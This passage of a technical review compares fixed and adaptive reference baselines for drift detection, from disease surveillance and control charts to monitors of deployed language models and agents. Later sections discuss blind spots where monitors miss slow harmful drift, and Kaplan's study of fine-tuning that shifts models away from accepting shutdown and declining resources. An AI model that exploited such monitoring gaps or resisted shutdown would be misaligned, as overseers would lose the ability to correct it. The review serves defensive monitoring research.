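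New York City's health department tried the same changes and kept only the adjustment for total visits and the minimum standard deviation. According to *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, the other two changes barely reduced the average error in the expected count. That is a poor reason to reject a longer baseline, because Tokars and colleagues found that it improved detection by making the standard deviation more stable, even though it left this error unchanged.

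The added increases lasted one day, so they ended before they could enter a baseline. The experiment supports using a 28-day baseline to detect sudden spikes, but it did not test how much a growing outbreak would raise such a baseline.

### The same weeks of past years

Agencies with several years of data can compare this week with the same season in the past. An algorithm that Farrington and colleagues published in 1996 does this, and England and Wales used it for more than 20 years to monitor weekly laboratory reports. For each organism it works as follows:

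1. Take the current week's counterpart in each of the last five years, plus the three weeks on either side, 35 weeks in all.
2. Fit a regression for the expected count, with a linear trend if the data support one, and allow the variance to be a multiple $\phi$ of the mean.
3. Calculate a standardised residual $s_i$ for each past week, which measures how far its count lies above or below the fitted value.
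4. Give weeks with $s_i > 1$ a weight proportional to $1/s_i^2$ and the others an equal, full weight, then fit the regression again.
5. Predict the current week's count and raise an alarm if the actual count exceeds an upper limit, typically set for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

Step 4 keeps past outbreaks from raising today's limit. Suppose an organism normally causes ten cases a week with Poisson variation, but three of the 35 weeks had 40 cases each. The unweighted average of all 35 weeks is 12.6. If the estimates are accurate, each 40-case week has a residual of about 7.2 and so a weight of about 1/52. The weighted average is then 10.1.

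The weighting also reduces the influence of some ordinary weeks, since about one normal week in six has a residual above 1. For normally distributed data, one round of reweighting makes the estimated mean 0.14 sigma too low and the estimated sigma 11% too low, which raises the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to about 1.5%. In *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (2012), Noufaily, Enki and colleagues blame the algorithm's many false alarms on this excessive down-weighting and on the small number of baseline weeks.

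Their revision, published in full in 2013, reduces the weight only when the residual exceeds 2.58. By the same calculation, this gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. The revision also uses all weeks of the year, with a ten-level seasonal factor, and always includes a trend. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* advises against going back more than five years to get even more data, because methods of collecting and reporting data change.

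Noufaily and colleagues also tried giving less weight to weeks that had triggered an alarm, a softer form of gated updating, and got broadly similar results.

Down-weighting depends on an outbreak standing out from other weeks, so it does little against one that is still small. Salmon and colleagues explain that the revised method leaves the latest 26 weeks out of the baseline for this reason. The seasonal factor makes such a long gap possible. An increase that lasts several years still enters the baseline, and the trend term then treats it as normal growth.

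### Did the revision help?

Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, tested the old algorithm and two versions of the new one on 20 years of reports from England and Wales. They split each organism's series into background cases and outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year and added them back. This gave them realistic data with known outbreaks for 959 organisms.

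| Algorithm | False-alarm rate per week | Outbreaks detected | Mean delay, outbreaks of 11 weeks or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.63% | 57% | 1.3 weeks |
| Revised, negative binomial limit | 0.76% | 51% | over 2.4 weeks |
| Revised, quasi-Poisson limit | 0.87% | 53% | over 2.4 weeks |

Across the 959 organisms, the revision reduces false alarms from about 16 a week to seven or eight, but the agency misses a few more outbreaks and detects the longest ones at least a week later. Enki and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, and Public Health England adopted the negative binomial version. The revision changed several features at once, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the 26-week gap.

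*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) tested algorithms on simulated daily data, with 100 series for each of 16 types of health data. The revised Farrington algorithm raised false alarms on 1.9% of days without a short outbreak, C1 on 7.8% and C2 on 16.6%. C1 and C2 were among the fastest to detect outbreaks, but at those rates each series would produce a false alarm every week or two, and few agencies could investigate that many.

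C2's poor result seems to contradict the earlier finding that its gap did not worsen performance. A likely reason is that this comparison ran EARS and Farrington on seven-day moving totals. Successive totals share six of their seven days, so they are strongly autocorrelated and the estimated standard deviation is too small. Today's total shares fewer days with C2's baseline than with C1's, so it differs more from the baseline mean, even without an outbreak.

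The moving totals also made the Farrington algorithm slower to detect outbreaks. RAMMIE, a regression method that Public Health England built for daily counts, typically detected them two to three days earlier and raised false alarms on 4.7% of days.

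## Can a monitor tolerate harmless change without moving its reference?

Surveillance agencies update their baselines and then try to keep outbreaks out of them. A team can instead keep the reference fixed and decide in advance how much change to accept. The chart then raises an alarm only when the process moves further than that, so a harmless shift doesn't cause repeated alarms.

### Limits around a tolerated range

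R. A. Freund described a chart of this kind, the *acceptance control chart*, in 1957. ISO's standard for these charts, *Control charts* (2020), gives the example of a die that punches out machine parts. The die wears at a rate that depends on the hardness of each batch of metal, so the process level keeps shifting. Small shifts do no harm, and the factory only needs to know when to repair the die.

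The factory chooses an acceptable level, which is the most distant mean that the chart should almost always accept, and a rejectable level, which is the nearest mean that it should almost always reject. The control limit lies $z_\alpha$ sigma beyond the acceptable level, where $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm at that level.

Suppose the assistant's team tolerates refusal rates from 4% to 6%. Sigma is 0.62 percentage points at 4% and 0.75 at 6%, so with $z_\alpha = 3$ the limits are

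$$4\% - 3 \times 0.62\% \approx 2.1\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 6\% + 3 \times 0.75\% \approx 8.3\%.$$

An adaptive baseline would reach the same upper limit after adjusting to a rise in the refusal rate to 6%, but its limit would keep rising if the rate did.

Tolerance slows detection. The table gives the average number of days until an alarm, using the sigma for each rate. The last column is for a CUSUM that adds up each day's excess over 6.5%, halfway between 6% and a rejectable 7%, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 2.8 percentage points.

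| True refusal rate | Original chart | Acceptance chart | Acceptance CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 370 | over 50,000 | almost never an alarm |
| 6% | 13 | 740 | 740 |
| 7% | 2.1 | 17 | 6 |
| 8% | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

*Optimized Control Charts using Indifference Regions* tunes CUSUM and EWMA charts to ignore small, unimportant shifts. The CUSUM nearly always performed better, though the EWMA seemed more robust.

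With the original chart, testing more prompts each day made harmless shifts more of a nuisance. Here, more prompts bring the rejectable level closer to the acceptable one:

$$(z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma = \text{rejectable level} - \text{acceptable level},$$

where $\beta$ is the chance of missing a process at the rejectable level. To catch a 7% refusal rate on 90% of days, the team would need about 10,800 prompts a day. Setting $\alpha$ at 5%, a common choice according to ISO, cuts this to about 5,200. The standard justifies 5% by noting that few processes run continuously at the acceptable level. An assistant that settles at 6% after an update would do exactly that, and would cause a false alarm every 20 days.

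The assistant's refusal rate drifts by 0.01 points a day and leaves the tolerated range on day 100. The acceptance chart alarms after about 170 days on average, when the rate is 6.7%. The original chart takes about 75 days, so its alarm usually comes while the rate is still acceptable.

Acceptance limits also don't depend on the reference mean, so a short or contaminated reference can't put them off centre. They still depend on sigma, and ISO restricts the method to processes whose within-sample variation is stable and much smaller than the tolerance. The assistant hardly meets the second condition, because its tolerated range is only about three sigma wide.

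### Subtracting an expected trend

If the team knows how a process should change, it can subtract the expected change and chart the rest. J. Mandel proposed this *regression control chart* in 1969. For tool wear, SAS's *Displaying Trends in Process Data* fits a trend to the sample means and charts the residuals, which for a straight line are

$$r_t = x_t - (a + bt).$$

The expected value moves along a fixed trend line. Simulations by Whaples (2015), in *Quality control chart for tool wear*, suggest that a chart can be based on residuals from this line. Risk adjustment in surgery works the same way, using each patient's predicted risk instead of the trend.

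An error in the slope makes the line's predictions less accurate over time. A line fitted to 30 days of data has a typical slope error of 0.021 sigma a day, so 100 days later its prediction is typically off by 2.4 sigma. A factory that replaces its tools regularly never has to extrapolate that far.

A residual chart also raises no alarm for wear that follows the fitted line, however large the total, so the factory needs a separate limit on total wear. Subtracting a line fitted to the assistant's slow rise in refusals would hide the fault itself. The team should subtract a trend only if it knows the cause and has reason to think the trend is harmless.

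### The probability that the rate is still acceptable

Instead of testing each day's value against a limit, the team can estimate the current refusal rate and calculate the probability that it lies in the acceptable range. Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, does this for rates that drift. The method assumes that the rate $\theta_t$ takes a small random step at each time:

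$$\log\frac{\theta_t}{1-\theta_t} = \log\frac{\theta_{t-1}}{1-\theta_{t-1}} + u_t, \qquad u_t \sim N(0, s^2).$$

A computer then tracks the rate with several thousand guesses:

1. Draw the starting guesses from the range of rates that the reference data support.
2. At each time point, move every guess by a random step.
3. Give more weight to guesses that make the new count more probable.
4. Add up the weights of all guesses inside the acceptable range, and raise an alarm if the total falls below a threshold.

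The estimate adapts to every new count, while the acceptable range stays fixed. If the team assumes that the assistant's rate typically moves by 0.05 points a day, the estimate behaves much like an EWMA with $\lambda = 0.065$. Under the steady drift, the estimate passes 6% about two weeks after the true rate does, though chance variation will often set off the alarm earlier. But with a threshold of 50%, an assistant that stayed at a tolerable 5.9% would set off the alarm on nearly a quarter of days.

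Ross tested the method on simulated batches of 500 items with a normal defect rate of 1% and a tolerated maximum of 2%. The defect rate began to rise after batch 50, passed 2% at batch 71 and reached 4% at batch 110. Ross chose the threshold by simulating normal operation and aiming for one false alarm in 200 batches. With 5,000 guesses, this gave a threshold of 98.5%.

| Alarm when the probability of an acceptable rate falls below | Average delay after batch 71 | Alarms starting before batch 71 |
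|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 0.03 batches | 1.59 |
| 50% | 2.9 batches | 0.26 |
| 10% | 9.0 batches | 0.006 |

The delay in the first row is tiny because nearly every chart was already signalling when the rate crossed 2%. The threshold in that row triggers an alarm when the chance of an unacceptable rate reaches just 1.5%. For a team that wants to tolerate rates up to 2%, the threshold in the second row is a better choice.

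The method gives no general guarantee on false alarms, whose rate depends on how realistic the simulated normal operation is. Counting defects requires a label for each item, but refusals can be counted without an answer key.

Ross tested the effect of contaminated reference data on a related method for processes that switch between a normal and a faulty state. The data were times between failures, with a failure rate of 10 in the normal state and 40 during the first fault. When an average of 5% of the 50 reference observations came from the faulty state, the mean detection delay rose from 6.6 observations to 6.9. With 10% contamination, it rose to 7.2, and the method missed no faults.

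These effects are mild partly because the fault quadruples the failure rate, while 10% contamination raises the estimated normal rate only to 10.8. A smaller fault could be harder to detect. The drift-tracking method should be less sensitive to contamination than this one because its acceptable range doesn't come from the reference data. Ross did not test this.

### Testing whether the error rate has risen too far

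A team that cares about wrong answers can set a tolerance on the error rate directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test that raises an alarm only when errors have increased by more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$. It has three steps:

1. Calculate an upper confidence bound $U$ on the original error rate from a labelled reference. This bound stays fixed.
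2. After each new labelled answer, calculate a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the average error rate since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm if $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

The lower bounds hold simultaneously at all times, so the team can check them after every answer. The chance of *ever* raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%, whereas an ordinary control chart is certain to raise one eventually. The guarantee requires independent observations and a bounded measure of error, but allows the data to drift in any way.

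Suppose the assistant's original error rate is 10% and the team tolerates 15%. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the upper bound from 1,000 labelled examples was about 2.5 points above the measured rate. With the same margin here, $L_t$ would have to pass 17.5% to trigger an alarm.

The average since deployment can be slow to reflect a fault. If the error rate rises from 10% to 20% after 100 normal days, the average reaches 15% 100 days after the rise and 17.5% after 300. The earlier normal days dilute the fault, much as old data slow an expanding baseline. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas propose starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any test does. This version guarantees a minimum average run length but no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

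In one experiment, researchers gave distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones, with a tolerance of 10%. The only distortion that consistently caused an alarm was moving the digit within the image, which looks the least harmful to a person. A team that judged the distortions by eye could easily have tolerated this one by mistake.

The test needs true labels, which are expensive if people have to check the answers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the cost by adding labels from a second model. Suppose that the second model marks 12% of a large set of answers as wrong. On a small set that people have also checked, it marks 10% as wrong and they mark 20%. The corrected estimate is

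$$12\% + (20\% - 10\%) = 22\%.$$

Because of this correction, a poor second model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, and the limit on false alarms still holds.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that received harder questions from step 200 onwards. Each step supplied one answer with a true label and 15 without. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The test with true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 530, and the combined test at about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the second model and an adjustable weight on its labels, the alarm came at about step 450. These gains are modest, and the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. In a separate test on images, a method that used no true labels never raised an alarm, although the error rate had passed the limit.

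### Adapting to new inputs

A deployed model's error rate can rise because users ask harder questions, even if the model answers each kind of question as well as before. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts to such changes and raises an alarm when adaptation fails.

Their monitor scores each new answer by how far it is from the truth and calculates a *conformal p-value*, which is roughly the share of reference scores that are at least as large. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The monitor bets imaginary money that the p-values are not evenly spread. A bet on small values, for example, multiplies the stake by 1.4 if the p-value is 0.1 and by 0.6 if it is 0.9. As long as nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that an initial stake of 1 ever grows to 100 is at most 1%. The monitor can therefore raise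 an alarm when the running total, called a *conformal martingale*, reaches 100.

To adapt to new inputs, the monitor reweights the reference. Suppose the reference contains 900 easy questions with 5% wrong answers and 100 hard ones with 20%, for an overall error rate of 6.5%. If live traffic becomes half easy and half hard, each hard question gets a weight of 5 and each easy one 0.56. The expected error rate is then 12.5%, and the monitor raises an alarm only if the live error rate is higher.

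The two approaches can disagree, as in this example, where users now get nearly twice as many wrong answers. A test with a two-point tolerance and the same 2.5-point margin as before would eventually raise an alarm, because the new error rate of 12.5% is above its limit of 11%. The weighted monitor would not, because the model handles each kind of question as it did before. Prinster and colleagues design that monitor for systems that report a range of possible answers, and the reweighting warns users by widening those ranges when inputs become harder. A chat assistant that gives a single answer does not provide this warning.

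The main monitor needs a true label for every point. A second monitor uses only the inputs, without labels, and starts the reweighting when it detects a change. It also helps explain alarms. If both monitors raise one, the new inputs are probably too different from the reference. If only the main monitor does, the relation between questions and correct answers has probably changed.

In a test on medical spending data, a harmless change in the inputs set off an ordinary conformal martingale but not the weighted one. In a test on images with increasingly severe brightness changes, the weighted monitor tolerated the two milder levels and raised an alarm at the most severe.

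Prinster and colleagues also compared how quickly two methods detect a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm set at 1%, their monitor needed 116 to 190 data points on three data sets, while the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, with a tolerance of zero, needed 537 to 803. When both methods were instead set for an average run length of 20,000, the ranges were 102 to 156 and 111 to 193, so most of their monitor's advantage disappeared.

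The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the weights are exactly right, but a classifier has to estimate them. Oda (2026) rebuilt the monitor in *What Changed?*, and the rebuilt monitor raised false alarms on two of five stable data streams at every threshold tried. It also missed three of five changes in one type of simulated data, although it detected stronger changes within about 50 points. Oda was promoting a rival method and ran few trials, but the false alarms suggest that a team should test the weights on stable data before relying on the guarantee.

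The reference also isn't completely fixed, because new points join it until the reweighting starts, as in an expanding baseline. If the assistant's answers slowly got worse while users asked the same kinds of questions, there would be no input change to trigger the reweighting, and the worse answers would keep joining the reference. A team worried about slow drift should keep the original reference data separate from the start.

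### Late labels

People may take weeks to check an answer, and a test on the error rate can't react until they have. Oda measured this with a method that monitors inputs and their relation to outputs separately. Without a label delay, the method needed 1,300 points to detect a change in the relation. Delaying the labels by 1,000 points raised this to 2,300, and a delay of 2,000 raised it to 3,300. The delays didn't affect detection of changed inputs because it needs no labels.

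A team can avoid some of the delay by scoring an anchor set with known answers every day, but this won't reveal errors on new kinds of questions. After an input alarm, it could also label more answers instead of retraining at once, which may be wasteful. In Oda's experiment, retraining after a harmless input change used 2,000 labels and improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

### Choosing what to tolerate

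Every method in this section that uses a tolerance depends on choosing it well. ISO allows a factory to set the acceptable level on an "arbitrary basis" if experience shows that shifts too costly to correct stay within a narrow band. That makes sense for a die that still makes parts that fit, but if the assistant's refusal rate often reaches 6%, that doesn't show that users can accept that rate.

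The team also loses this protection if it resets the reference after each alarm. With a tolerance of one percentage point above the reference, the permitted rate rises from 6% to 7% and then to 8%. A fixed limit prevents this, and Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their test works equally well with one, such as a minimum accuracy of 80%.

Even a sensible tolerance covers only the harm the team thought of. In another check, Ross set up the method for two-state processes on the assumption of higher failure rates, then simulated a fall from 10 to 5. The method missed the first such episode in 77% of runs. A fall in failures may be welcome, but a fall in refusals could mean the assistant has started to answer dangerous requests.

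A harmful change can also leave an average within its tolerated range. Suppose nine of the assistant's 1,000 prompts ask about medicine doses, and an update makes it refuse all nine. Patients who ask about doses no longer get an answer, but the overall refusal rate rises from 5% to at most 5.9%, which is within the tolerated range.

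## What has been found in monitoring deployed models and agents?

Drift detectors, the usual tools for monitoring deployed machine-learning models, test whether new data differ from a reference. Most take that reference from the model's training data, a fixed early stretch of live data, the stretch just before the current one, or a window whose length adjusts automatically.

The conventional reference is the training data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, defines data drift as a shift of the inputs away from the training data. This reference is fixed, but live data may differ from it on the first day. A detector can then signal drift before anything has changed, much as a surgeon's results can be out of control from the start when compared with a risk model fitted elsewhere.

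ADWIN (adaptive windowing) is the best-known window that sets its own length. Like the window that Davis and colleagues used for hospital models, it grows until its older and newer parts clearly differ, and then drops the older part. The test for a difference is easy to get wrong. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, the ADWIN detector never raised an alarm because the code left out a term from the threshold formula. A team could easily mistake the lack of alarms for a stable process.

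### Fixed and moving references in e-commerce

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested drift detectors for the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, using both a moving and a fixed reference. On public data streams with known change points, they compared each block of 5,000 points with the 5,000 just before it. In three of the four families of streams they plot, the best detector's p-value fell below 5% around every change and was high again between changes, as expected once the moving reference consists of data from after the change.

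The test of the fixed version used a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol's recommendation system. The researchers added artificial labels, changed the rule behind the labels about 60% of the way through, and compared each of 50 successive blocks with the same early sample. When the changes were strong, affecting 5% to 10% of all labels, the best detector's statistic correlated at 0.94 with the true size of the drift. The detector flagged 80% of the changed blocks and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. One false alarm in each of the four scenarios would produce that 3.2% rate, and the same outlying block probably caused all of them. When fewer than 0.6% of the labels changed, no detector worked reliably.

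A simpler test, which checks each column separately, raised an alarm on every block, changed or not. Some columns behaved like ID numbers, and the reference was the first rows of a separate table, so its IDs differed from those in later blocks, even unchanged ones. A larger reference taken the same way would not have helped.

The two versions ran on different data, so the study can't show which reference works better. The practical reason Pullu and colleagues give for the fixed reference at Trendyol is that it needs much less computing.

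### Agents that learn on the job

Helm and colleagues applied both fixed limits and adaptive baselines to the same data. They simulated five agents, each built on the language model GPT-4o-mini with a store of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers. The other ten, like questions about the weather, had answers that changed with a probability of 4% at each step. Each agent started with a fifth of the answers and had to get the rest by asking the others.

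Agents that kept the first answer they heard dropped to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent memories did much better, so agents had to keep changing their behaviour to stay useful. This change repeatedly set off false alarms at the lower limit of a chart that used steps 100 to 300 as its fixed reference. A chart with a 200-step rolling baseline stayed mostly within its limits. However, when the group's behaviour deteriorated slowly, the rolling limits mostly moved with it.

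Helm and colleagues conjecture that any monitor that tolerates all legitimate learning will miss some slow harmful change. They give arguments only for the two kinds of chart they studied. For the fixed chart, they argue that a legitimate shift of more than three sigma causes an alarm with near certainty. This conclusion holds even for a shift just above three sigma. Such a shift puts only about half of the points outside the limits, but an alarm still follows within two points on average.

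Their charts measure how much the agents' responses change, not whether the responses are right. Accuracy on the 40 fixed questions stayed close to perfect while the agents learned. A chart comparing that accuracy with a fixed reference would therefore have caused few false alarms, and it could have shown even a slow decline on those questions. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because a harmful change might not affect the answers to the fixed questions, but a team that knows some of the right answers is in a better position than the conjecture suggests.

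The evidence has other limits:

- The comparison of the two charts shows one simulated system, with one small model and with every agent able to talk to every other.
- Each plotted value depends on later data, because the method computes its map of the agents' behaviour from the complete record. A live monitor would have to fix the map using an early period, and bad data from that period would distort it.
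- The agents' memories carry over from step to step, so successive points are autocorrelated, and some of the fixed chart's alarms may come from limits that were too narrow.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) cites this work as a sign that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn. It also lists what can drift in a deployed system besides users' prompts: the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, the feedback it receives and the policy on refusals. A team that records only the model's version with its reference will struggle to explain an alarm caused by a change in any of the others.

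### Two moving averages at Target

The American retailer Target runs a monitor in which both sides of the comparison move. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe how OpenAI's model o3 grades a sample of product recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. The monitor treats any grade of 3 or less as an alert about that recommendation. It also keeps a history of the average score and the alert rate for each type of recommendation, and runs two checks on it:

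1. The check for abrupt drift compares the latest run with the average of the past seven days. It warns if the score has dropped by 1.5 points or the alert rate has risen by 15 percentage points.
2. The check for gradual drift compares the 7-day average with the 30-day average. It warns at a gap of one point in the score or ten percentage points in the alert rate.

Suppose the average score falls steadily by $b$ points a day. Data in the 7-day window are 3.5 days old on average, and data in the 30-day window are 15 days old. Once the decline fills both windows, the gap between their averages is

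$$15b - 3.5b = 11.5b.$$

The gap stays the same size however far the score falls. It reaches one point only if $b$ is at least $1/11.5 \approx 0.087$, so a decline slower than about 0.09 points a day never triggers the score warning. The table compares this check with one that measures the same 7-day average against a fixed reference, with the same one-point threshold. The comparison ignores random variation.

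| Fall per day | Fall in 30 days | Largest gap, 7-day and 30-day averages | First score warning from MOSS | First warning with a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.58 | never | day 24 |
| 0.08 | 2.4 | 0.92 | never | day 16 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.15 | day 21 | day 14 |
| 0.20 | 6.0 | 2.30 | day 11 | day 9 |

The alert-rate check is somewhat more sensitive. In Target's data, when one type of recommendation or one version of the system scores a point lower than another, its alert rate is typically about 15 percentage points higher. If a decline over time follows the same pattern, a gap of about 0.7 points would trigger a warning, and a fall of about 0.06 points a day would produce that gap. At 0.05 points a day, neither check would trigger a warning, and recommendations of substitute products, which averaged 6.5 in one run, could fall to 3.5 in two months.

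The check for abrupt drift doesn't help detect slow declines, because it compares the latest run with an average centred only about 3.5 days earlier. Moderate sudden drops can also go undetected. After a lasting drop of $D$ points, the gap between the 7-day and 30-day averages peaks at $D(1 - 7/30) = 0.77D$ on the seventh day and then shrinks. Any drop of less than 1.3 points therefore stays below both score thresholds. A drop of 1.5 points keeps the gradual warning on from about the sixth day to the tenth, when the 30-day average has fallen far enough for the warning to stop, even though the score is still low.

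Leaving the latest seven days out of the 30-day average would widen the gap from $11.5b$ to $15b$ under a steady decline of $b$ points a day. That would lower the slowest detectable decline, but only to 0.067 points a day.

Judging by sampling noise alone, Target could also use a tighter threshold. Scores between 1 and 10 can't have a standard deviation above 4.5. The smallest group in the published run has 247 recommendations, probably for about 25 products, which makes roughly 1,000 products in a week's 42 runs. With that maximum standard deviation, the 7-day average has a standard error of about 0.14 points, so the one-point threshold is about seven standard errors away. This estimate excludes the real variation that promotions and seasons add. Nesen and colleagues say they have not yet measured detection delays or false-alert rates, and that operators chose the thresholds by judgement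 to limit the number of alerts.

MOSS is meant to be used with a fixed calibration set, which o3 regrades from time to time to reveal changes in the judge itself. This precaution is sensible because small changes can badly affect a judge. When the team gave GPT-5 a prompt tuned for o3, the probability that it scored a good recommendation above a bad one fell from 0.84 to 0.53, barely above chance. But the calibration set cannot reveal a slow decline in the live recommendations, which only the two moving averages track.

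In over six months of operation, MOSS has found two confirmed defects, one of which filled gaps in lists of children's books with adult novels. Low grades for individual recommendations revealed both, so the evidence supports MOSS's fixed grading standard more than its drift checks. A defect already present when the history began would produce no gap between the averages for the drift checks to detect.

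### A speed limit set by the length of the test

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, also reports a speed below which drift escapes detection, but with a fixed reference. Hong trained software agents to control four simulated walking robots, and a second model for each robot to predict its next sensor readings. Large prediction errors suggest something has gone wrong. In each test, the first 300 steps provided the reference. Over the remaining 700, Hong added a growing error to the robot's velocity readings.

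For every detector and robot, the share of tests with an alarm rose steeply from near zero to near 100% as the drift got faster. The drift speed at which this rise occurred varied with the robot and the detector's settings, ranging from 0.0003 to 0.004 units per step for one robot, HalfCheetah. Hong describes slower drift as absorbed into normal variation.

With a frozen reference, though, the difference from normal keeps growing until the test ends. At those speeds, the readings for HalfCheetah are off by 0.2 to 2.8 units after 700 steps. A slower drift would reach the same error later, so doubling the length of the test should roughly halve the threshold speed. Hong did not vary the length, so the experiment shows only which drifts a detector can catch within 700 steps. It is not evidence that a slow enough drift would go undetected forever against a fixed reference, as a slow decline does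 with Target's moving averages.

Hong also found that no detector flagged an error that swung up and down every 100 steps, and concludes that prediction errors contain no information about such drift. But the swings were much smaller than the steady drifts, which may explain much of the result. At a setting of 0.01, the steady drift reaches 7 units by the end of the test, while the swing never exceeds 0.01. The largest swing tested was 0.5 units, and many of the detectors also missed an error of that size when it came from a steady drift.

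The frozen reference also caused false alarms. On the robot Walker2d, the detector raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of tests with almost no drift, depending on its settings. A CUSUM did so in over 95% of tests without drift. Hong concludes that CUSUM charts are unsuitable for this signal because its normal level moves. Successive steps of a walking robot are also strongly correlated, so a longer reference and limits that allow for autocorrelation might have prevented many of these alarms.

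For the one-legged robot Hopper, the detection delay mattered more than the threshold. When the error grew by 0.05 units per step, the robot fell after 25 steps on average, before any detector had raised an alarm. Hopper is an extreme case, since it also fell in about half of the tests with almost no drift. Still, an average detection delay is of little use until a team compares it with how long the fault takes to cause harm.

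### Dialogues without a healthy start

Hong's robots had 300 normal steps, but the dialogues Ali Şenol studied in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (November 2026) began to go wrong almost at once. Şenol looked for early warnings in 30 dialogues of 100 turns with each of three language models. The models had to keep track of something like a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and every turn ended with a question that had one exact answer.

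Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in dialogues whose questions stayed easy. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the whole conversation, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 65% and 71%.

The planned monitor averaged quality over 20 turns. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 61% in turns 1 to 5 and 25% in turns 6 to 20, so the first complete average was 34%. The monitor then skipped another 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, after nearly all of the loss had happened. Accuracy also fell sharply in the dialogues of constant difficulty, which were meant to supply the thresholds. In most configurations, no threshold for accuracy kept false alarms at or below 5%. With the other measures of quality, the detectors caught at most 11% of the planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

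Şenol then tested the detectors on the dialogues with summaries, where only the planned changes remained. Eighteen of these dialogues had a planned change, and the table shows how many of those changes a CUSUM on accuracy detected. The second version of the CUSUM, which Şenol added after seeing the results, uses turns 1 to 30 as a fixed reference and can raise an alarm much earlier.

| Model | Planned monitor | Fixed reference, turns 1–30 |
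|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 6 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 15 |

However, the second version also raised false alarms in three of Llama's 12 stable dialogues. It can't detect the early collapse, because that happens inside its reference period. In a real deployment, nobody knows the right answers.

Measures that can be computed without knowing the correct answers did worse. A CUSUM on logical coherence, with the same fixed reference, detected five of 18 changes for Llama and eight for Gemma. During GPT-4o-mini's collapse, coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model was reasoning consistently from a wrong state, which such measures cannot reliably detect even with a perfect reference.

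Detection is difficult partly because one dialogue contains little data. If accuracy is normally 80%, a single check on a 20-turn average with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the drop is at least 24 percentage points. Pooling the same turns from six dialogues reduces this minimum to 10 points, and pooling 18 reduces it to 5. In a trial with groups of six, the detector caught every planned change in both models. But each model had only two stable groups for comparison, so even with no alarm in either, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%.

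With pooling, a team could also use the first five turns of many dialogues as a fixed reference from before the decline and compare later turns with it. In GPT-4o-mini's 30 dialogues, the fall from 61% to 25% is about eight standard errors if the answers are independent. They aren't fully independent, but a difference that large would still be easy to detect.

The three models are well behind current ones. Şenol also tried a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, but left it out because even the hardest questions were too easy for it. It is therefore unknown how fast a current model would decline over 100 turns.

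### Comparing a model with its earlier self

If the data stream contains no trustworthy reference, a team can use an earlier version of the model as the reference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks a model the same questions before and after a change. The questions test dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting shutdown or declining unneeded resources. A second language model classifies each answer as aligned or not aligned, and drift is the change in the share of aligned answers.

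Kaplan tested two dispositions with 30 questions each, in six wordings, and a third with 35 harmful requests. Kaplan had every model answer everything twice to measure how much the results vary by chance. Across 40 versions of the models, the two sets of answers on self-interest typically differed by about three percentage points. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

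On self-interest, the smallest drift that the method detected 80% of the time was about three points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, because about 95% of its answers were aligned and they varied little. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. A better judge would help little because most of the noise comes from the model under test.

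Kaplan then fine-tuned the models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to create drift of known strength. The table shows the percentage-point change in Qwen's share of aligned answers on self-interest, compared with a version fine-tuned only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
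| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A team that tested only with reasoning on would correctly find no drift at 75% in that setting. If an operator later switched reasoning off to save money, the model would behave very differently. The reference therefore has to cover every setting in which the model will run.

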